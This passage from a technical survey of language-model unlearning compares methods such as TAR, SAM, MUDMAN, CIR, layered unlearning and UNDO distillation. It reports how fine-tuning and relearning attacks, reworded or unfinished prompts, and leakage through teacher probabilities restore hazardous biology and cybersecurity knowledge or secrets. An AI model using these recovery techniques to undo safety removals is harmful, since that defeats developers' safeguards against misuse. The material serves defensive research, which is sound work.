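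When the secrets were in the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and nothing had been unlearned, the final answers leaked 15.2% of them. Counting leaks in the summaries too raised this to 68.2%, and the other outputs added nothing. In the main comparison of thirteen methods, StaR, which filters the written reasoning, seemed to work when the secrets were in the database. It cut leaks in the final answer from 83.2% to 46.3%, but the tool results still showed the secret for 85.7% of questions, about the same as before. Unlearning the weights can't help in such cases, because the agent, like a specialist model with a search tool, can look up what was removed.

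An agent that stops working can also look as if it has forgotten. In one control, Yu and colleagues loaded a LoRA correction trained without the secrets, while the secrets were available in the prompt, text collection or database. The agent leaked nothing, but the correction disrupted it so badly that 92.8% of its runs ended in a formatting error.

The next table shows five ways of unlearning secrets stored in Llama's weights. The multiple-choice test offers four possible values for each secret. The leak score runs from 0 to 1 and includes partial disclosure.

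| Model | General usefulness | Multiple choice | Failed agent runs | Leak score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.90 | 100% | 46% | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 59% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.13 | 61% | 94% | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.90 | 95% | 31% | 0.39 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.91 | 98% | 45% | 0.59 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.90 | 95% | 98% | 0.07 |
| Never saw the secrets | 0.90 | 11% | 63% | 0.07 |

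A model trained to answer "I don't know" matches the leak score of the model that was never trained on the secrets. But it still picks the right value 95% of the time when given the options, and its agent almost never completes a run. Recognition fell further on Mistral-7B, where the model was still fairly useful after NPO and chose correctly 40% of the time, compared with 14% for the oracle.

Yu and colleagues also ran twenty published methods on secrets held in the weights of three models. None demonstrably removed the secrets, and a different method came first on each model. On Llama, 16 of the 20 left an agent that failed at least half the time, although the untreated agent already failed on about half its runs. A separate method, ECO, uses a filter to scramble the person's name before it reaches the model. It came close to ideal behaviour on Mistral and Qwen, but the secrets stayed in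 the weights, and the researchers had specified exactly which people the filter should block.

FLAT, which trains the model to refuse, had the best result on Llama. None of the six outputs revealed a secret in full, even when the researchers reworded the questions or used unfinished sentences that drew the secrets from the untreated model 70% of the time. The FLAT-trained model completed those sentences with plausible but wrong details. A model that had never learned the secrets would do the same, so Yu and colleagues claim only that FLAT resists extraction, not that it removes the knowledge. On Mistral, FLAT had no leaks only because every agent run failed, and on Qwen its leak score was still 0.24.

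## Unlearning updates designed to resist reversal

Because a few dozen steps of fine-tuning undo most unlearning, several groups have redesigned the update so that its effects last. Some simulate the fine-tuning during unlearning and train the model to resist it. Others restrict which parts of the network the update can change, or unlearn in stages so that no single change suppresses everything. These groups report large gains, but later tests by other groups have mostly found smaller ones. All the evidence comes from general models with at most 9 billion parameters.

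### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which simulates fine-tuning inside the training loop. It begins with ordinary unlearning, pushing the internal state at each token of hazardous text towards a random vector. It then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
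2. At intervals during those steps, measure how uncertain the copy's predictions are on other hazardous text.
3. Work out which change to the copy's weights would make the predictions more uncertain, and apply that change to the original model.
4. Train the original model on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.

The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[-H(\text{attack}(\theta))\right]+\mathcal{L}_{\text{r}}(\theta),$$

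where $H$ is the entropy of the predictions, which is highest when every token is equally likely. The third step is a shortcut, since an exact calculation would have to trace each weight's effect through all 64 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried raising the copy's ordinary loss instead of its entropy. The model then learned to make the loss jump at the start of the attack, after which the copy quickly recovered.

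They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 kinds of fine-tuning, using 500 steps by default. The table shows accuracy in per cent for biology.

| Method | Unrelated MMLU subjects | WMDP after unlearning | WMDP after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| TAR, lower $\lambda$ | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| TAR without simulated attacks | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
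| TAR without initial unlearning | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |

Nearly all of TAR's durability comes from the simulated attacks. At full strength, TAR lowers the model's general-knowledge score by almost 13 points, about 5 of which are due to the simulated attacks. Training runs 750 rounds of 64 simulated fine-tuning steps, or 48,000 steps in total, on eight A100 processors.

In the last row, fine-tuning on average made the model worse at the hazardous questions. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when TAR blocks recovery, the fine-tuned model usually does badly on retained subjects too. Much of TAR's resistance may therefore come from fine-tuning breaking the model, which would fit the poor fluency that Che and colleagues found in TAR models. Tamirisa and colleagues also warn that a little forget-set material in otherwise harmless training data could ruin an honest customer's model. Fine-tuning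 on economics did work. It raised economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7% and hazardous biology accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%, but it used a learning rate ten times lower than in one of their biology attacks.

TAR is weaker against attacks that weren't simulated during training. One attack, which trains first on harmless text and then on hazardous text, restored biology accuracy to 58.7% when Tamirisa and colleagues left it out of the simulations, compared with 29.7% when they included it. Some attacks that used learning rates outside the simulations or parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA also succeeded. In attacks of 1,000 steps, the outcome could depend on the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues missed this in the first version of their paper because a software fault had overridden the random seeds.

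In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the most damaging fine-tuning settings, running 40 trials for each attack on each model. They measured whether models still refused harmful requests, not whether the models had lost knowledge. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, a public TAR model's highest score was only 0.12 below the undefended model's. The TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model, and badly formatted answers accounted for only 0.08 of that gap. When the team applied TAR themselves to three models, average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one and didn't improve on the others. Tuning a version of TAR against a weak attack reduced harmfulness after that attack from 0.39 to 0.22, but harmfulness after a full-strength attack was still at least 0.82.

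### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) rehearses a much cheaper attack. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, replace the simulated fine-tuning with a single small shift of the weights, $\delta$, in whichever direction undoes the most unlearning:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{f}}(\theta+\delta)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{r}}(\theta),\qquad \delta\approx\rho\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{f}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{f}}(\theta)\|}.$$

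Each training step computes the gradient of the forget loss, shifts the weights by $\delta$, recomputes the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies this second gradient to the original weights. This requires one extra gradient calculation on the forget set.

For a small $\rho$, this is roughly the same as minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{f}}+\rho\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{f}}\|$. Suppose two models both have a forget loss of 1, but the gradient has length 50 in one and 5 in the other. With $\rho=0.01$, the penalised losses are 1.5 and 1.05. Training therefore leads towards models like the second, where small changes to the weights undo less of the unlearning.

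The next table shows Zephyr-7B's percentage accuracy after fine-tuning on examples from the forget set. Łucki and colleagues measured 64.4% accuracy on the biology questions for the untreated model.

| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology after unlearning | 20 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44 | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 |
| NPO with SAM | 42 | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 |
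| NPO with weight averaging | 46 | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 |

SAM mainly delays recovery, since sixty examples still restore about three quarters of the original margin above guessing. NPO with SAM also held up better than plain NPO after fine-tuning on unrelated news, school maths or film reviews, which is closer to what an ordinary customer might do. The damage to general knowledge comes mostly from NPO, since versions based on RMU kept MMLU at 57%. However, the RMU versions relearned more easily than NPO with SAM.

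With $\rho$ set to 0.001, SAM gave little protection, and at 0.1 it interfered with unlearning. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) later combined SAM with several unlearning losses and found that its benefits were inconsistent and often came with a loss of usefulness.

### MUDMAN: masking harmful updates

Sondej and colleagues wanted to avoid damaging retained skills in the first place. Developers usually let unlearning do some damage and repair it by training on the retain set, but the weights are already highly optimised, and finding good values again takes a lot of computation. MUDMAN works as follows:

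1. Periodically copy the model and train the copy on the forget set, so that it regains the unwanted skill.
2. Compute the unlearning gradient on the copy and divide it by its length, so that updates don't fade as unlearning proceeds.
3. Compare each entry with a running average of the retain-set gradient. Set the entry to zero if the signs differ.
4. Apply what is left to the original model, which also trains on the retain set.

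A small unlearning step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the retain loss by about $-\eta\,g_{\text{u}}\cdot g_{\text{r}}$, where $g_{\text{u}}$ is the unlearning gradient and $g_{\text{r}}$ is the retain gradient. For example, if $g_{\text{u}}=(0.6,-0.3,0.2)$ and $g_{\text{r}}=(0.1,0.4,0.05)$, their dot product is $-0.05$, so the step would raise the retain loss. Masking the second entry of $g_{\text{u}}$ makes the dot product $+0.07$, so the step would lower the retain loss.

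Sondej and colleagues tried to remove Python and biology knowledge from three models, the largest with a billion parameters. They tuned each method over hundreds of trials. They report that MUDMAN beat TAR by 40%, mostly because of the masking. Their version of TAR omitted the initial unlearning, which probably made little difference, since Tamirisa and colleagues' results after fine-tuning hardly changed without it.

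Accuracy on WMDP fell only modestly. A model without unlearning scored only 43.5%. One of the researchers called the drop "underwhelming" in a discussion under *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on the same work. Roger, who had written the paper on relearning with Deeb, commented there that methods of this type tend to be weak against attacks not used in training. The researcher replied that the copying step had seemed fairly general in their experiments, but they hadn't checked this rigorously. TAR failed against the attack left out of its simulations, which supports Roger's view.

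Cai, Choi and colleagues give some independent support for selectivity in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026). In every setting they measured, changes that raised the loss on forget data tended to raise it on retain data too. Their method removes the component of the forget gradient that points along the retain gradient. They judge it mainly by how closely the resulting model matches a retrained one, which is a different goal from surviving fine-tuning.

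### Collapse of Irrelevant Representations

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France. The model also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly. An update affects other texts in proportion to how much their activations overlap with those of the forgotten text, and the activations for these two facts mostly overlap.

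For example, let France be $(3,1,0)$ and Spain $(3,0,1)$, where the first coordinate means "a question about a capital". The dot product of France with itself is 10 and its dot product with Spain is 9, so the update affects Spain 90% as much as France. Deleting the shared coordinate changes France to $(0,1,0)$ and reduces its dot product with Spain to zero.

CIR finds such shared directions automatically, on the assumption that whatever is common across many texts is irrelevant to the particular fact:

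1. Pass the forget set through the model and store the activations entering each feed-forward layer and the gradients returning to it.
2. Compute their averages and principal components, the directions along which they vary most.
3. On the next pass, remove the average and the top 24 components from each activation, and the average and top 36 from each gradient.
4. Multiply the remaining activations by the remaining gradients to form the weight update. Recompute the components after each pass.

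Sondej and Yang combine this with a loss called MLP breaking, which reduces the overlap between a feed-forward layer's output on forget texts and its original output. They stop when the model's loss on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%.

On Llama-3.1-8B, CIR reportedly reduced accuracy after relearning by 80 times as much as the best earlier method on biology questions and 30 times as much on cybersecurity questions, even though the earlier methods were allowed to do 30 times as much damage. The ratios are large partly because the earlier methods had almost no lasting effect. Since accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, the best earlier method must have lowered it by about one point at most on biology. CIR took only about five minutes on one A100 processor.

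However, the forget set paraphrased the facts being tested, with three sentences for each fact, whereas Li and colleagues had kept the test questions out of theirs. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that real protection would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. They also acknowledge that CIR suits facts better than tendencies, whose representations are common across texts. A code-review model's ability to write exploits may also rely on such common representations, which would make CIR less suitable for removing it.

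Xiao and colleagues retested CIR on the same model with Deeb and Roger's relearning test. They also propose an addition, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the most variable directions from the internal state before computing the unlearning loss. The table shows their cybersecurity results.

| Method | Rise in Wikipedia loss | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
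| None | 0% | 57.6% | not tested |
| RMU | 20.7% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with CIR | 0.6% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 0.6% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP breaking | 13.2% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 0.1% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 0.1% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

CIR nearly eliminated the general damage, but how well the unlearning withstood relearning still depended heavily on the loss function. With RMU, most of the knowledge came back. With MLP breaking, the model regained 17 points in cybersecurity, about five of which only brought it back up to chance. The unlearning held up better in biology, where accuracy was 29.7% after relearning, compared with 64.0% originally. Sondej and Yang suspect that some of the apparent recovery in cybersecurity comes from questions that are easy to guess. Among the questions on which relearning helped, the correct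 answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% among the others.

MCU reduced recovery further, but it was sensitive to its settings. When Xiao and colleagues removed only two directions in the biology test, accuracy after relearning was 36.7%, worse than with CIR alone.

### Layered Unlearning

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, start from the idea that ordinary unlearning adds one *inhibitor*, a mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten material at once. Fine-tuning on any part of that material removes the inhibitor, and everything returns. Their method tries to create several inhibitors by dividing the forget set into parts:

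1. Unlearn part A while training the model to keep B, C and the ordinary retain set.
2. Unlearn A and B together while keeping C and the retain set.
3. Unlearn all three parts while keeping only the retain set.

The first stage has to suppress A without suppressing B or C. If that suppression survives the later stages, relearning C shouldn't revive A. Qian and colleagues tested this with RMU on Zephyr-7B, using either multiple-choice questions or running text for relearning. The table gives WMDP accuracy in per cent, first for ordinary RMU and then for the layered version.

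| Relearned part | Tested part | Relearning from questions | Relearning from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 41 → 31 | 48 → 44 |
| C | A | 43 → 26 | 50 → 36 |
| C | B | 39 → 34 | 44 → 42 |
| A | B | 41 → 40 | 45 → 49 |
| A | C | 45 → 50 | 49 → 54 |
| B | C | 46 → 50 | 48 → 54 |

The protection works in one direction. Relearning a later part revives less of the earlier ones, but relearning an earlier part revives the later ones at least as much as before. A developer could put the most dangerous material first, but can't control which part someone will later train on. Changing the relearning data from questions to text also removed much of the benefit. Using SimNPO in place of RMU made the protection more symmetrical. For example, relearning A from text brought C back to 40% instead of 54%.

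Each extra part adds another round of unlearning with its own settings to tune. The number of pairs the model must tell apart grows as $k(k-1)/2$ for $k$ parts, and Qian and colleagues expect this to limit the method to a few parts. They allowed models to lose up to 10% of their accuracy on the retain set.

### Why unlearning reverses

Sondej and Yang argue that fine-tuning can reverse ordinary unlearning because the unlearning makes a fact inaccessible by breaking general representations that many other facts share. An attacker's training data uses those representations too, so fine-tuning repairs them and restores the forgotten fact along with the others. As evidence, they continued 50 unlearning runs past the point where the retain loss had risen by 0.1%. Fine-tuning restored accuracy at most to its level at that point and did not recover what the model had lost earlier.

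They explain Deeb and Roger's recovery rates of 88% or more in the same way, since that study allowed 5% damage. The two thresholds aren't directly comparable, because Deeb and Roger limited the drop in accuracy on retained material, not the rise in loss. All 50 runs also used variants of CIR on one model and one set of questions.

If collateral damage from unlearning makes the removed knowledge easier to recover, that damage matters even in a specialist model whose general knowledge nobody needs. The developer of a headline sorter might not mind if unlearning ruined the model's knowledge of history, but that damage could let someone recover the virology.

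The rival explanation is that unlearning silences the old circuitry without removing it. Sondej and colleagues had suggested this earlier to explain why MUDMAN's retrained copy helps: once a circuit stops affecting the output, backpropagation no longer reaches it, so unlearning stalls until the copy reactivates it. Qian and colleagues' inhibitors are a similar idea. One of Sondej and Yang's own results also fits this explanation. A loss that only lowered the score of the forbidden answer's tokens was very good at stopping the model from producing the answer, but the model could still recognise it among four options. Lee and colleagues also found that a network trained to match an oracle's outputs almost exactly still relearned the forgotten skill faster than the oracle did.

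Xiao and colleagues instead focus on which directions of the internal state change. Unlearning mostly alters the directions that vary most across forget texts, and relearning restores these first. In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change along direction $k$ that relearning reverses in $T$ steps:

$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Since the most variable directions are also widely shared, disturbing them would both damage general performance and be easy to undo. Damage would then be a symptom of a reversible update and not its cause.

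Their data suggest that damage can't be the whole explanation. Adding MCU to MLP breaking and CIR left the rise in Wikipedia loss at 0.1% but cut recovery from 17 points to under 6. In a test on historical dates, RMU with CIR raised the loss by 10% and MLP breaking with CIR by 1%, yet accuracy after relearning was similar, at 37.4% and 39.4%. The more damaged model may have been worse at relearning, which would hide some of the difference.

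A better test would hold the damage fixed and vary what unlearning targets. Researchers could apply CIR's filter to two losses, one that acts only on outputs and one that breaks internal representations. They would stop both runs at the same tiny rise in retain loss and the same accuracy on forgotten facts, then compare how quickly the models relearn. Unlearning should last in both models if damage explains its durability, but the model with the output loss should recover much faster if silenced circuitry does. Sondej and Yang couldn't make this comparison with the older methods because none lowered accuracy by more than one point within the 0.1% limit.

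Researchers could also test, without retraining, whether a model still holds the facts it was trained to forget. While the model runs, they would reset only the most variable directions of its internal state to their values in the original model. These directions must not distinguish one fact from another, or the reset itself could supply the answers. If the answers returned immediately, the later layers must have kept the knowledge.

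## Distilling a student from an unlearned teacher

The unlearning updates described so far all modify the weights that learned the unwanted capability. With distillation, a developer unlearns the capability in one network, trains a new "student" network on its outputs, and discards the original weights. In small networks, the student relearns the capability far more slowly than the unlearned teacher does, but the process takes nearly as much compute as retraining. Results on a model of practical size are weaker, and a student can learn more from its teacher's outputs than the training text contains.

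### A near-perfect imitation that still relearns

Most unlearning methods train a model until its outputs look right. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when that training succeeds completely by making a model imitate an oracle, a model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) had already done this with image classifiers, as an idealised step towards a practical unlearning method, and called it oracle matching.

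Lee and colleagues set up two cases. In the first, where Korean was the capability to remove, the reference model was a 100-million-parameter network trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the oracle was an identical network trained only on the English. In the second, a 300-million-parameter network learned all four arithmetic operations, while its oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

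They then trained two students to match each oracle's output probabilities on both forbidden and permitted material. One student started from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. The KL divergence from the oracle fell almost to zero for both. Finally, they fine-tuned both students and the oracle on the forget set for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and recording the best result at each step.

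The student that started as the reference model quickly relearned Korean, or multiplication and division. The student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The test was severe, using about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. Even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% on problems it had never been trained to solve before the test, so the speed of relearning is more informative than whether the skill returns.

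A network with only two weights shows how identical outputs can conceal such a difference. Let its output be

$$f(x)=a\,b\,x,$$

where $b$ stands for the skill and $a$ for the connection that carries it to the output. The reference model has $a=1$ and $b=5$. The oracle lacks the skill and always outputs zero, so imitating it means minimising $\tfrac12(abx)^2$. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}=a\,b^2x^2,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b}=a^2b\,x^2.$$

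With small training steps, these gradients keep $b^2-a^2$ at its starting value of 24, so when $a$ reaches zero, $b$ is still $\sqrt{24}\approx4.9$. The imitation is then perfect and both gradients are zero, so further imitation would not reduce $b$. A new network that starts at $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$ also ends with an output of zero, but with $b\approx0.17$.

Suppose someone fine-tunes both networks to produce the old output of 5 at $x=1$, with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01. The networks start with the same outputs, but because their weights differ, the first step, which changes the output by $5\eta b^2$, moves the old network's output by 1.2 and the new one's by 0.0015.

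Real networks are much more complicated, but Lee and colleagues' result shows that they can behave the same way. The result also means that testing outputs alone, however thoroughly, cannot establish that a capability is gone from the weights. Collateral damage can't easily explain the fast relearning either, because a student that matches the oracle on permitted text has little damage to repair.

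### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who had an oracle could simply deploy it. In practice, an unlearned model has to stand in for it as the teacher. Lee and colleagues call this method Unlearn-and-Distill:

1. Apply ordinary unlearning to the reference model. They tried gradient difference, maximum entropy and RMU.
2. Train a randomly initialised network of the same design to match the unlearned model's output probabilities on the original training text.

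The distillation text still includes Korean or multiplication problems, and it needs no labels. Only the unlearning step needs labelled examples, which made up less than 0.01% of the training data in the language case.

The maximum-entropy teacher came close to the ideal on language. Its loss on Korean rose from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. The model's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would produce a loss of $\ln 256{,}000\approx12.45$. The teacher's predictions on Korean text were therefore nearly useless for teaching a student Korean.

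With all three unlearning methods, the students relearned much more slowly than their teachers did, and some came close to the oracle. The arithmetic student taught by the RMU model had the least impressive result. Its teacher had done worse than the maximum-entropy one at both retaining and forgetting, with 62% accuracy on the retained problems and 6.8% on the forgotten ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student's resistance to relearning depends on how well its teacher separates what it should retain from what it should forget.

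An unlearned teacher's accuracy may understate how much of the removed capability a student can learn from it. If the teacher gives the right product a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.3, it scores zero on that problem, but the student learns to reproduce both probabilities. Over hundreds of thousands of problems, the probabilities on right answers could give the student a usable signal.

A bad teacher can harm the wanted abilities too. Zhong and colleagues replaced DUET's prompted teacher with a model damaged by gradient ascent. The student forgot little of what it was supposed to forget and lost much of its general knowledge. When it copied the damaged teacher only on the forget set, it forgot more, but still less than with ordinary DUET. The student also started from the original weights, so even with a good teacher it would still have been vulnerable to the problem that oracle matching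 revealed.

### UNDO: starting from a damaged copy

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper alternative, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts the student as a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher, then distils the teacher's outputs into it. If $\theta$ are the teacher's weights and $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, the student starts at

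$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N.$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how much of the old network to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha=0$ the student is an exact copy of the old network, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is a new random network.

For $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, the formula becomes

$$\theta' = 0.4\,\theta+0.06\,N.$$

A weight of 0.050 combined with a noise value of −0.030 becomes $0.0200-0.0018=0.0182$. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, which does a lot of damage because the effects multiply from one matrix to the next. Attention scores, for example, depend on the product of two weight matrices, so for the same input they fall to $0.4^2=0.16$ of their former size.

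The damaged copy still contains most of the information in the old weights, since dividing it by 0.4 gives $\theta+0.15N$. Any lasting removal at this setting must therefore come mainly from the distillation that follows, which rebuilds the abilities the teacher displays and provides little training signal for rebuilding the rest. In the two-weight example, shrinking reduces $b$ from 4.9 to 1.96, which cuts the initial speed of relearning to 16% of its previous value, but the network would still relearn much faster than a new one.

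Lee and colleagues distilled each damaged copy until it recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained task, or had gone through the original training data once. They measured robustness as

$$R=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}-P_{\text{unlearned}}},$$

where each $P$ is performance on the forgotten task after relearning. Suppose fine-tuning brings the unlearned model back to 80% accuracy and the oracle up to 50%. An UNDO model that reaches 65% then has a robustness of 0.5.

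Robustness increased with $\alpha$, and so did the training needed to repair the student. On language, even $\alpha=0.2$ noticeably slowed relearning, and robustness rose roughly linearly with computation. On arithmetic, robustness improved meaningfully only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the oracle's robustness with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch on filtered data. That comparison counts training steps, so it leaves out the extra computation of running the teacher at each distillation step.

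The amount of noise mattered much less than $\alpha$. In the same small networks, UNDO with $\alpha$ at 0.6 and $\beta$ at 0.1 also withstood 500 steps of relearning better than RepNoise and sharpness-aware minimisation.

Roger, whose own relearning tests appear earlier, found the results underwhelming. Commenting on Lee and colleagues' summary of the work, he noted that reaching even half the oracle's robustness took about 30% of the compute needed for retraining, which he called "brutally expensive". He had hoped for nearly full robustness at about 1%. The researchers replied that this trade-off hadn't been available before and that the exact percentages shouldn't be taken as fixed. Roger later granted that a weak version of UNDO that uses little compute could be a useful trial before a full distillation run.

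One commenter in that discussion had expected full distillation to take about a tenth of the compute of retraining, but it took about as much. The researchers thought this might be because they had left the distillation temperature at 1, or because they had trained the original models only briefly, so retraining took relatively little compute.

Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, later drew a stronger conclusion in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He argues that a network's abilities share so much structure that robust removal must take effort proportional to the amount of structure that has to change. On this view, enough damage to the weights is necessary but not sufficient for lasting removal, and the search for a low-effort method may be misguided.

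Sondej and Yang's CIR took only minutes and largely withstood relearning in biology, which is evidence against the broadest form of that claim. But CIR targeted a limited list of facts, whereas Lee and colleagues removed whole skills, such as reading Korean. The claim may still hold for skills, even if it doesn't for such lists.

### Tests on larger models

Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a general model from Google, after using maximum entropy or RMU to unlearn hazardous biology or cybersecurity knowledge. They set $\alpha=0.25$ and $\beta=0$, so the student began as the unlearned model with every weight reduced by a quarter. They tried to restore the knowledge with several combinations of training data, text length and learning rate.

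UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects and with both unlearning methods, but it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88 points. Other methods achieved a similar balance between lasting removal and general knowledge, whereas in the small networks UNDO was clearly ahead.

The researchers blame undertraining. They had 300 million tokens for distillation, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion on which Google had trained the model. In the small networks, recovering from $\alpha=0.6$ had taken about 35% of the training corpus for language and 20% for arithmetic. Higher settings of $\alpha$ were therefore out of reach on Gemma-2-2B, as the MMLU scores after distillation show:

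| $\alpha$ | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

Undertraining is a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't test it by distilling for much longer. Hazardous biology may also be harder to separate from general knowledge than Korean is from English. If Gemma-2-2B also needed 35% of its original corpus, distillation would require about 700 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues' runs took around seven hours each on one H200 processor. At that speed, distillation would take roughly 16,000 processor-hours, or twelve weeks on eight processors. A large company could afford this, and a small one might, but the small one would probably not have the original training data.

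The 25% at $\alpha=0.6$ needn't rule out UNDO for a task-specific model. A headline sorter has to recover only its ability to sort headlines, which might take far less text than recovering full MMLU performance. Strong damage would then be practical for the models that need the least general knowledge. This is only a possibility, because the experiments covered just Gemma-2-2B and the small purpose-built networks.

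Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used distillation to transfer safer behaviour to larger models from a small teacher that had been made safer during its original training. The students were ordinary pretrained models, including Llama-3-8B. They wrote responses to safety-related prompts and were trained to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. The researchers then fine-tuned the students on school maths and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the success rate rose by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 for a version that had received only standard safety training.

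Shang and colleagues report that the approach also makes unlearning more robust. But their students keep their original weights and learn to imitate a safer model, much like the student that relearned quickly in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Fine-tuning on school maths shows whether the new behaviour survives ordinary use, but not how fast a removed capability would return if someone trained on the forbidden material.

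### What the teacher's probabilities can reveal

A student that starts from random weights doesn't inherit anything hidden in the old weights, but it can still learn from information in the teacher's outputs. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, studied this by training a teacher to memorise random labels for random inputs, then distilling it into a student using only some of those inputs. Because the labels were random, the student could not work out the remaining ones by finding a rule.

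In a small example with three possible labels, a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for 60% of the inputs got about 50% of the held-out labels right. A student trained on the labels alone got about 30%, no better than guessing.

The simplest case, a linear classifier with two labels, shows where the extra information comes from. The teacher gives the first label the probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x/\tau}},$$

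where $w$ are its weights and $\tau$ is the temperature. Anyone who knows $p$ can rearrange this to get

$$w\cdot x=\tau\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Each training example provides one linear equation in the teacher's weights. If there are 1,600 weights, 1,600 independent examples determine all of them, and the student can then reproduce every label the teacher memorised. A plain label gives only the sign of $w\cdot x$.

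Behrens and Zdeborová found similar leakage in a small transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. They stopped training the teacher after it had memorised its 3,830 examples but before it had discovered the rule. A student trained on enough of those examples at a temperature of 10 could answer all the memorised problems held out from its own training. On problems the teacher had never seen, the student did no better than the teacher. At a temperature of 0.1, where the probabilities are almost plain labels, the student's performance no longer depended on the teacher. They also found some leakage from a GPT-2 model that had memorised random associations.

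These teachers could still have answered questions about the held-out facts. The results therefore show a risk for developers who skip unlearning and only leave the forbidden subject out of the distillation data. An unlearned teacher is safer, because a student that copies it perfectly also fails on that subject. In the two-weight example, the output is zero whatever the value of $b$, so no student could learn $b$ from it. The remaining danger is that a teacher fails direct questions about the subject but still reveals information about it in its outputs on related text.

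Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a company that has two data centres, one in a secret location. Even if the distillation text mentions only the public location, the teacher may give both locations a high probability when it predicts the place name, and the student will learn both. In a preliminary experiment on children's stories, they distilled an ordinary teacher on text filtered of forbidden material, and the student acquired the forbidden ability anyway. The same approach did work for Korean and English, which hardly ever appear in similar contexts.

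Distilling a student from an unlearned teacher doesn't always prevent fine-tuning from restoring the removed ability. In another story experiment, researchers removed a small model's ability to write stories involving trees, then distilled that model into a smaller one. Fine-tuning the smaller model still restored the ability easily. Trees can turn up in almost any children's story, so a teacher's predictions on other stories may reveal a good deal about trees.

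Roger and the researchers disagreed about how far this applies to RMU. He suspected that an RMU model produces noise on text it recognises as harmful and otherwise behaves almost exactly like the original. If so, distilling it would be little better than filtering out the harmful text and distilling the original model, and would have the same leaks. Addie Foote, one of the researchers, thought the small differences on harmless text were probably important. Neither had run the experiment, and Roger was only about 60% confident in his view.

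Lee and colleagues thought a different temperature might make distillation faster. Behrens and Zdeborová found that higher temperatures let a student copy its teacher from less data but also leak more of what the teacher memorised. A developer who raises the temperature to save computation should therefore repeat the relearning test.

### Teachers and students that share weights

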